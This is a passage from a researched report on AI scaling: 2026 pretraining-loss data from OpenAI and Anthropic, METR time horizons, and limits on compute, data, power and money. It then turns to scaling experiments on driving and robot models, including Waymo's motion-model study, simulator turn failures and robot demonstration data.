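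The other use of compute was generating those long chains of reasoning. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. A developer pays for pretraining once, but someone has to pay for the reasoning every time. Reasoning also takes time, and a car approaching a junction may have to act before a long chain is finished.

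Reasoning training produced large gains. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, R1, which added reasoning training to the same base model. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warned against crediting any single change, since more reinforcement learning, more run-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months. One of the four measures it examined, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration. On that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setting. If that explains the result, reinforcement learning improves what developers train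 for and carries over less well to other work.

There is also an arithmetical reason to expect part of this speed-up to fade. A developer that devotes 1 per cent of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold while only roughly doubling its total training compute. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total.

### The loss figures of 2026

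People argued about pretraining for two years without the most relevant data, because the leading companies kept their loss curves secret. Pachocki published OpenAI's curve in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. Both curves fall over time.

To compute the measure, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average would be 1.03. OpenAI calls this average the log-perplexity.

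According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token only from 40 to 47 per cent, but over 100 tokens the difference compounds, and the later model gives the actual code a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 does.

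Cotra and Denain put the start of the sevenfold faster fall in February 2026. Before that, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. The large run that was widely considered a disappointment had therefore lowered the loss. For most of this period, pretraining stood still in the models OpenAI chose to build its products on, and the company's progress came from post-training.

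Growth in compute alone can hardly explain why the loss suddenly began to fall faster. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the removable part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.18, so each year's fall depends on how many times compute doubles that year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast, a developer would have to fit seven years of doublings into one. If compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 37,000-fold in a year, and no developer has enough chips for that. Either data and methods improved a great deal, or progress in the earlier years was abnormally slow.

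gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they were abnormally slow. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. A rough calculation supports the idea. Suppose the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5 and the Chinchilla exponent applies to it. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 13 times as much effective compute. If the irreducible loss is 0.7, it takes about 1,100 times as much. Three years of growth at the rates given earlier would supply more than 2,000 times. On these assumptions the whole fall since 2023 required better methods as well as more chips, but no acceleration in either, and it would be a mistake to extend the 2026 slope into the future.

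The rival explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives this explanation some support. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. She adds that if compute is growing no faster than before, gains from better methods must be coming more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, for the overall rate of improvement to double.

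Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, offered a more ordinary explanation in late 2026: Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, only later. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models doubled once, in 2024, when reinforcement learning arrived, and the pace in Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. This explanation fits the public scores well, but outsiders can't test it against the redacted evidence.

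The loss measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its sample of held-out code is small. The researcher Toby Ord also suggested that newer models might do better on code just because developers now train them on more of it. Ivanov tested something close to this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 models with published weights and three kinds of text: code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. Losses on the three correlated strongly, so the choice of code probably matters less than Ord suggested.

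Ivanov's main result is that, among models with the same pretraining loss, later ones scored higher on Epoch AI's index, by 6.9 points a year. That is about half the rate at which the best open models improved, so roughly half of the progress came from something other than lower loss, most likely post-training and longer reasoning.

Progress in ability also did not speed up as sharply as progress in loss. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, close to the pace of the previous year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, so it would not capture such differences. METR says its note on the hypothesis was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

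### Time horizons

METR's own measure is easier to relate to work. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them or estimate how long they would take. They then run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model itself may be much faster or slower. Understanding AI describes one task of about eight hours, which is to speed up trading software by writing custom code for graphics chips while keeping all the software's functions.

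From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and in March 2025 it was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase a year, and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, described a similar pace and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

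Measurements at the upper end of the scale are uncertain. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. This raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, cut that of one GPT-4 version by more than half, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, so a horizon of many hours on that set depended largely on estimates of how long people would need.

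The tasks also favour what reinforcement learning is good at, because software can check most of the answers. METR added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models lag on such tasks but perhaps face no barrier to improving further.

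For cars and robots, the main difficulty is that the horizon is measured at a 50 per cent success rate. If a model with a horizon of 27 hours had the same chance of making a task-ending mistake in every hour of work, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, and 99.9 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about two minutes. Real mistakes don't arrive this evenly, but a model can have a long horizon and still fail too often for any taxi company to accept.

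### What could stop the growth

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 10,000 times |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | 50,000 times |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 | 80,000 times |
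| Delays within the training system | 3 × 10^31 | 1,000,000 times |

These are middle estimates with wide ranges. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year from GPT-4's level, it would reach the lowest of them in about 2029. On this analysis, the physical limits would allow the trend to continue until roughly the end of the decade.

Text may run short sooner. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how much text developers use per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the whole stock would train a model with 15 trillion parameters in a run of 2.7 × 10^28 operations, over a thousand times as many as GPT-4's run used. But Patel and Han note that developers now exceed that ratio by up to 100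 times. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations would use the whole stock, and developers passed that size in 2025.

Developers can respond by training larger models on less text per parameter, by repeating data, which helps less each time, or by having models write new text. Patel and Han did not test this synthetic text. They warn that progress in pretraining will stall if synthetic text adds little, because developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so many times. The losses of 2026 suggest that progress at OpenAI, at least, had not yet stalled.

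Power is the tightest limit in the table. A single site drawing 9 gigawatts in 2030 would need the output of about nine large nuclear reactors, and grid connections on that scale take years to build. Developers can avoid part of the problem by generating their own electricity or by spreading one training run over several distant sites. Spreading a run requires very fast links between the sites.

Chip supply seems more likely to affect how fast training runs grow than to limit how large they can get. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, expects only a fraction of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, announced for 2027, to be installed in 2028 and most of them by the end of 2029. On that schedule, a forecast that expects a new generation of models in the chips' announced release year will be about two years early. Google depends less on this timetable because it designs its own chips.

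Money could become the limiting factor before any of these. In October and November 2026 the main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Nvidia reported its doubled revenue after the worst day of the sell-off, but revenue follows decisions made months earlier, so it can't yet show whether more expensive capital has reduced orders.

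Nobody has a reliable date for this limit, but it can be estimated roughly from Nvidia's sales, which were running at about $460 billion a year. Three more doublings would bring them to $3.7 trillion, around 3 per cent of world output. Spending can keep doubling every year until about 2029 only if AI earns revenue on a similar scale, and after that it almost certainly has to slow.

Developers may also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026) modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

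Pachocki goes further, proposing that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to improve their training methods. If Ivanov's result for open models holds for the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, even stopping all further reduction in pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

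## Experiments on driving models

Unlike web text, driving data exist only if someone sends out cars to record them, so most of what researchers know about scaling in driving comes from a few companies with their own fleets.

These companies have studied two kinds of model. A motion model takes a description of the scene from a separate perception system, including the position and speed of each road user, and predicts where each one will go. An end-to-end model takes in camera images and outputs the car's path directly. The largest study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), tested whether motion models from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, follow the same scaling laws as language models.

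### Paths as sentences

The Waymo model receives five seconds of history: how the road users moved, what the traffic lights showed, and the shape of the road as a set of line segments. It then predicts the next 11 seconds. To make this resemble language modelling, the researchers turned each path into a sequence of tokens, one for every half-second. A token gives a correction to the movement just made:

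next position = current position + last movement + correction

If a car covered 5 metres in the last half-second, a correction of zero moves it another 5 metres in the next, and a correction of −0.5 metres moves it 4.5 metres, which is gentle braking. Sideways corrections describe steering. Most corrections are small, so a limited vocabulary of tokens is enough for smooth driving.

The model predicts eight road users at once, who may be drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. For each one, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each half-second step, based on the scene and on everything all eight have done so far. The eight predictions within a step are independent, so if a cyclist swerves in the third step, the car behind can't brake in response until the fourth. Running the model repeatedly, with a random draw at each step, produces different possible futures, such as one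 in which a car yields and one in which it doesn't.

The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The team split the data into 541 million training examples, many of which overlap because a new one begins every 1.5 seconds.

### The best size for a driving model

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters. At each of seven compute budgets, they tried several model sizes, training the smaller models on more examples, and fitted a parabola to the final losses. The lowest point of the parabola marks the best model size for that budget.

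The best number of parameters grew as compute^0.63 (±0.08) and the best number of examples as compute^0.44 (±0.06). A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. The two factors multiply to 12 instead of ten because the team fitted the exponents separately. For text, DeepMind's 2022 study recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

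At equal compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. The researchers suggest that this is because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres, and because driving seems to depend less on stored knowledge than language does. The small size is useful because the model has to run with little delay on a computer in the car.

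Loss fell as compute grew, but the curve flattened towards the high end, and a power law plus a constant fitted much better than a power law alone. The constant may be an irreducible loss, since nobody can know for certain whether another driver is about to turn left. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes mainly from the limited data set, overlapping examples and rather basic scene descriptions. If they are right, better data and perception would lower the constant.

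The researchers also trained some models only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, and these models could still predict the motion of Waymo's own car. This bears on the shortage of data, because ten observed miles were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by a Waymo driver. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, however, so footage from other sources may be less useful.

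### Waymo's simulated driving test

For a closed-loop test, the researchers gave each model a little extra training to plan only for Waymo's car along a given route. Each model then drove in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the simulated road users replayed recorded movements, and others could react. Ten times a second, the model produced 128 possible plans. The software chose the plan that was closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for progress, and carried out only its first tenth of a second. The researchers adjusted the bonus so that all the models drove about equally assertively, because a model could otherwise have avoided collisions by driving too cautiously.

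A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly further or less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell with compute, again along a power law plus a constant. This is the best evidence so far that scaling improves driving as well as prediction. But the two distance conditions measure similarity to a human driver, and the total doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. Taken literally, the constant means that some failures would remain at any scale.

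Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that their budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo's blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, makes a stronger claim, that developers can "begin to know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance. The study included no road tests, so it can't justify certainty about performance on the road.

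### DriveGPT

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, did a similar study with larger models. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained motion models with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million segments of human driving. Loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.102, close to the 0.095 that OpenAI had measured for text. They estimated that cutting their best loss by another 10 per cent would take 350 million more segments, almost three times the data they already had, and that a 20 per cent cut would take 1.4 billion more.

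Extra parameters lowered the loss only when there was enough data. With 21 million segments, model size hardly mattered. With 42 million segments, the loss stopped improving at about 12 million parameters, and with all 120 million segments, it stopped improving at about 94 million. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was therefore much too large for the data. However, the plans could still improve after the loss stopped improving, since those of a model with 163 million parameters had 8 per cent fewer collisions than those of the 94-million model.

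Huang and colleagues also let a model with only 8 million parameters drive a real car, and it produced each plan in under 50 milliseconds. In dense city traffic, it steered around two double-parked vehicles and returned to its lane. They give examples of such drives but no failure rate, so the drives don't show how reliable the model is.

### End-to-end models in simulators

Two studies of end-to-end models had less encouraging results than Waymo's. Open-loop errors kept falling as the data grew, but closed-loop driving stopped improving or improved much more slowly.

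Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Their fitted curve implies that lowering the error at the end of that path by another 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent would take 29,000 more, and 5 per cent would take 273,000 more. These figures may be too low, since a curve fitted to runs of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an accuracy that took 8,192. The model's small size caused part of the slowdown. A model with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

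In NVIDIA's simulator, the car only had to stay on a highway with little traffic. The average distance it drove before leaving the road rose until the training data reached 256 hours, and then stayed at about 1 kilometre, or about 36 seconds of driving at 100 kilometres an hour. A larger planning component did not help either.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto used 4 million driving demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. As the data grew, the distance between predicted and recorded paths fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188. In a simulator that reconstructed 100 recorded scenes, scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, but gains in safety and comfort slowed after a few hundred thousand demonstrations.

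Baniodeh and colleagues say their findings differ from earlier work because many earlier studies compared models of different designs, while they changed only the scale. That is a fair objection to many comparisons, but the NVIDIA and Li Auto teams also measured the effect of data within a single design. Other differences seem more important. Waymo had 15 to 55 times as many hours of driving and enlarged its models along with the data. Its models received positions and speeds, so the simulator did not have to produce realistic camera images. Choosing the most typical of 128 plans would also tend to remove outliers. Waymo's result may well hold for motion models with good perception but not for end-to-end models.

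Imitation may also be part of the problem. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained motion models on up to about 90,000 nine-second scenes. The simulator performance of models that imitated human drivers levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Models that instead practised in the simulator, using reinforcement learning, had far fewer collisions after training on at most 10,000 scenes.

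### Why good test scores can hide bad turns

Developers now compare end-to-end models mainly on NAVSIM. In this benchmark, a model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded moment, and the plan is scored by its simulated consequences. Open-loop measures of this kind looked promising in the comparison of eight driving systems described earlier. *DriveZero* (2026) presents a model that scores higher on NAVSIM than the recorded human driver.

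Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, found that models can achieve such scores and still be unable to turn a corner. On NAVSIM, four leading models passed 86 to 95 per cent of turns. The researchers then collected 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real scenes from recordings, and had six models drive them. The models passed 36 per cent on average, even though the rules were more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent. In nine out of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle, and most often it left the road or hit something beside the road.

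Small errors in direction were enough to cause these failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction made the models fail a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, while moving it 5 centimetres sideways made almost no difference. Correcting the direction of each plan, typically by less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns that the researchers tested. NAVSIM does not detect this weakness because it tests models only in or near positions that the human driver reached.

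Closed-loop results also vary between simulators. Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model, passed 66 per cent of the turns in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, but only 28 per cent in Odyssey, another simulator. Results depend on the task too. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model with 68 million parameters that took less than a day to train on eight chips. It beat Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim overall but did worse on turns, passing 54 per cent. Still, NVIDIA had trained the previous Alpamayo on 80,000 hours of selected driving, so a good training method can make up for a large difference in resources.

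Gao and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane but cannot turn at junctions. They retrained 5 per cent of its model's parameters. Training on recorded drives raised the model's pass rate in AlpaSim from 19 to 51 per cent, and a method called DAgger raised it to 76 per cent. In DAgger, the model drives in the simulator, a teacher program supplies the right action for each situation the model gets into, and the model trains on those actions. The pass rate rose from 11 to 56 per cent and from 3 to 47 per cent in the two simulators they had not used for training.

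More training of this kind does not always help. Gao and colleagues added examples of recovering from artificial errors to a model's training. The model then corrected 23 of 27 such errors, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without those examples, but it got no better at ordinary turns. *Lao Siji* (2026), which also adapts openpilot, reports negative results from adding more simulated drives and from training longer.

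There is little evidence from real cars. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a hazard that a model passed safely in one of five trials. The model passed it in four of five after open-loop training on its failures, and in two of five after closed-loop training. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap as large as even the largest difference here, between one and four, about 20% of the time, so the experiment can't show which method is better.

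### What an average leaves out

Path error, like loss, is an average, so it hardly reflects the rare moments that safety depends on. In NVIDIA's data, 91.8 per cent of the driving was lane keeping. Path error also measures only distance from the recorded path, so a metre too far along an empty lane counts the same as a metre into oncoming traffic.

In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models that generate driving video. From models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of a model with 9 billion to within 3.6 per cent. They also trained a smaller model on only 55 of their 5,500 hours, repeated almost 200 times, and its loss was 4 per cent higher than with the full collection. The missing footage presumably contained about 99 per cent of the unusual events, so the average loss can depend very little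 on them.

Jeon and colleagues looked for the same weakness inside their models. They trained simple classifiers to read predictions about nearby vehicles from a network's internal values. With more data, the networks became better at ignoring vehicles that didn't matter. But before near-collisions, the internal values reflected the dangerous vehicle's movement too late. When they corrected these predictions, the planned paths became safer.

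The events vary widely. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, a talk from Waymo, gave examples that included falling trees, stray toddlers and a barbecue grill dropping off a truck. Work zones are a less exotic example. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars had entered them, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

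### The arithmetic of rare failures

Rare failures are also hard to measure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse than a human driver, n must be large enough that a car with the human rate would get that far without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

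n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required if no one dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths. Injuries are easier to assess. People report about 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

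Serious crashes are so rare that even a very large set of recordings includes almost none of them, which also limits what a model can learn by imitation. At human drivers' rates, Waymo's 5.6 million training miles would contain 0.06 deaths and about four reported injuries.

Power laws also make failures harder to reduce. If failures are proportional to data^(−a), cutting them tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much data. The table applies this formula to published results, on the optimistic assumption that each curve continues without reaching a floor.

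| What falls as data grow | Exponent a | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in DriveGPT's plans, from 2.2 to 120 million segments | 0.41 | 280 times as much |
| The same, from 21 to 120 million segments | 0.18 | 320,000 times |
| Path error, Li Auto | 0.188 | 210,000 times |
| Loss, DriveGPT | 0.102 | 6 billion times |

The two exponents for collisions are rough because each comes from only two published points, but they suggest that the early gains took much less data than the later ones. Each further tenfold cut in failures multiplies the data needed by the same factor again. With an exponent of 0.5, which is better than any in the table, that factor is 100. A developer starting with Waymo's 447,000 hours would then need 45 million hours for the first tenfold cut, 4.5 billion for the second and 450 billion for the third. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year,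 or 100 billion hours at 30 miles an hour, so the third cut would require more than four years of all the driving in the country.

### Targeted data and simulation

Developers hope to need less data by choosing it carefully. Zheng and colleagues picked two kinds of manoeuvre that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples of each, keeping the total amount of data the same. Path error on these manoeuvres fell by 9.7 to 16.9 per cent. According to their power law, doubling the entire data set would have cut the average error by about 12 per cent. Adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples therefore reduced error on these manoeuvres about as much as adding a couple of million ordinary ones would be expected to reduce error in driving generally. The method works only for problems the developer has already identified, and Zheng and colleagues measured the gain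 in an open-loop test.

Simulation can reduce the amount of testing even further. Suppose another car cuts dangerously across the road once in a million miles, and a driverless car fails to cope with one in 1,000 such cases, or one in a billion miles. On the road, a developer would need about 3 billion miles without such a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher. In a simulator that stages only this event, 3,000 successful runs would be enough, provided the developer knows how often the event happens and can simulate it realistically.

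Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives closed-loop simulation this role and mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. Simulators can supply training data as well as tests. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi trains an end-to-end model by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator. Adding simulated data gave *DriveZero* its best closed-loop results, which were measured in a simulator it had not trained in. But rare events are as scarce in a learned simulator's training data as in a driving model's, so the simulator may be least realistic for the events developers most need to simulate.

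Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models to benefit from scaling laws, but it rejects a pure end-to-end design because engineers can't easily tell how such a model reaches its decisions. A separate safety system in each car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision.

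## Experiments on robot models

A company that runs a fleet of cars gets driving data as a by-product. Very few robots do varied work with their hands, so developers have to produce most of the training data for robot models on purpose. Much of the research on scaling in robotics is therefore about which data are worth producing.

### From images and instructions to movements

Most general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output movements. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, breaks the camera images into tokens and processes them together with the words of the instruction. A separate network, the action head, takes this output along with the robot's current state, such as the positions of its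 joints, and produces a short sequence of movements. In one set-up the sequence has 16 movements, and the robot carries out eight of them before it takes new pictures and plans again.

The action head can't just predict the average of what people did. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the cup. One way to avoid this is flow matching, in which the training software mixes each recorded movement with random noise:

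noisy movement = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded movement

The number t sets the mixture, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement), and the network learns to predict the recorded movement minus the noise. If the recorded movement is 3 centimetres to the right and the noise is −1, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 1 and the network should predict 4. In use, the action head starts from fresh noise and takes four steps, each a quarter of the predicted difference, so from −1 it goes to 0, 1, 2 and 3. Different starting noise can lead to a path left or right of the cup, but seldom to one through it.

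### Ways of getting data

The most direct way to record movements for the action head is remote control. A person steers the robot's arms while a computer records the camera images and motor commands together. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone must also supervise the robot and reset the scene after each attempt. Operators also tend to work slowly, because they can't feel what the robot touches and the robot responds with a delay.

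A person can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held copy of its gripper with a camera attached. The person does the task in any kitchen or office, and software works out the gripper's path from the video. In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed ten demonstrations of pouring seasoning. A standard hand-held gripper took about 19 minutes including processing, and their smartphone-based one took about five and a half. The phone also warned users as soon as it lost track of its position. In a room with few visual landmarks, the warnings and replays cut the share of faulty recordings from 30 per cent to zero.

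Video of people at work is even cheaper. In a press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video, and claimed the "first true scaling law in robotics". Video shows where hands went but not how hard they pressed, and a human hand is built differently from a gripper. Broader pretraining may help to overcome that difference. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, reported in December 2025 that skills began to carry over from human video to robots once it had pretrained its model on enough different scenes, tasks and types of robot. If that holds generally, experiments on models with narrow pretraining will make video look less useful than it is.

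Simulators can produce demonstrations in any quantity, but simulated objects don't look quite like real ones. In *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by heavily distorting colours at the start of training and gradually restoring them, so that their model learned to rely on shape first. They trained it mostly on simulated demonstrations, then had it collect tableware from a conveyor in a real canteen. It succeeded in 97.2 per cent of more than 10,000 operations over seven days, without any training data from that canteen. They also question whether the scaling recipe of language models suits robots, because models trained on the largest robot data sets still perform poorly in unfamiliar surroundings. However, their own result comes from a single task in which shape matters much more than appearance.

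Gu and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, used an AI agent to build simulated worlds for training robot models. The agent builds a simulated copy of a scene from photographs or video, makes variants with different objects, layouts and lighting, and tests whether the variants behave properly. Models trained in these worlds also worked on real robots. They improved with more simulated practice, and models that practiced in more varied worlds handled new conditions better than models with the same amount of practice in less varied ones.

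Robots can also learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. This produces data about the situations a robot actually gets into, but it works only if the robot already succeeds some of the time. Until recently, researchers mostly used it to improve one task at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had models practise many tasks together, and the models also got better at tasks they had not practised. The gain grew with the number and variety of training tasks. It was much larger when the researchers trained a second network to estimate how well each action would turn out than when the model copied its own successful attempts.

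### Variety matters more than repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) did the most to show which data matter. Lin, Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Each model learned a single task, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug or putting a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers recorded each task in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each, and trained models on 1 to 32 of these place-object pairs. They tested every model in eight new places with new objects. A tester awarded up to three points for each step of the task, and the researchers scaled the total so that a perfect performance scored 1.

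The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of pairs. More demonstrations in the same place stopped helping at about 50 per pair, with scores levelling off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations for 8, 16 and 32 pairs. The researchers then tried 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in 87.5 and 90 per cent of trials in new places, respectively.

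Raising the score further would take many more pairs. Lin and colleagues predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. Since 32 pairs had given about 0.93, this implies an exponent of roughly 0.5, and a score of 0.999 would take around 100,000 pairs. Each of their curves had only six points, which they considered too few to estimate an irreducible error, so they left it out. If there is one, the robot may never reach 0.999, however many pairs are added.

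A larger network for processing images raised the score for pouring water from 0.66 to 0.90, but a larger network for generating movements brought no improvement. Without pretraining on other images, the score was 0.03.

Later tests gave consistent results on variety but not on the shape of the curve. Fang and colleagues repeated the mouse task with 64 pairs and 1,600 demonstrations and again found a close fit to a power law. They also studied corrections, in which the phone shows the model's planned path and the user records a better one where it looks wrong. These corrections were up to twice as efficient as ordinary demonstrations. On a block-sorting task, 48 corrections from one room raised the average score in other rooms from 0.66 to 0.87, and 48 corrections spread over four rooms raised it to 0.93.

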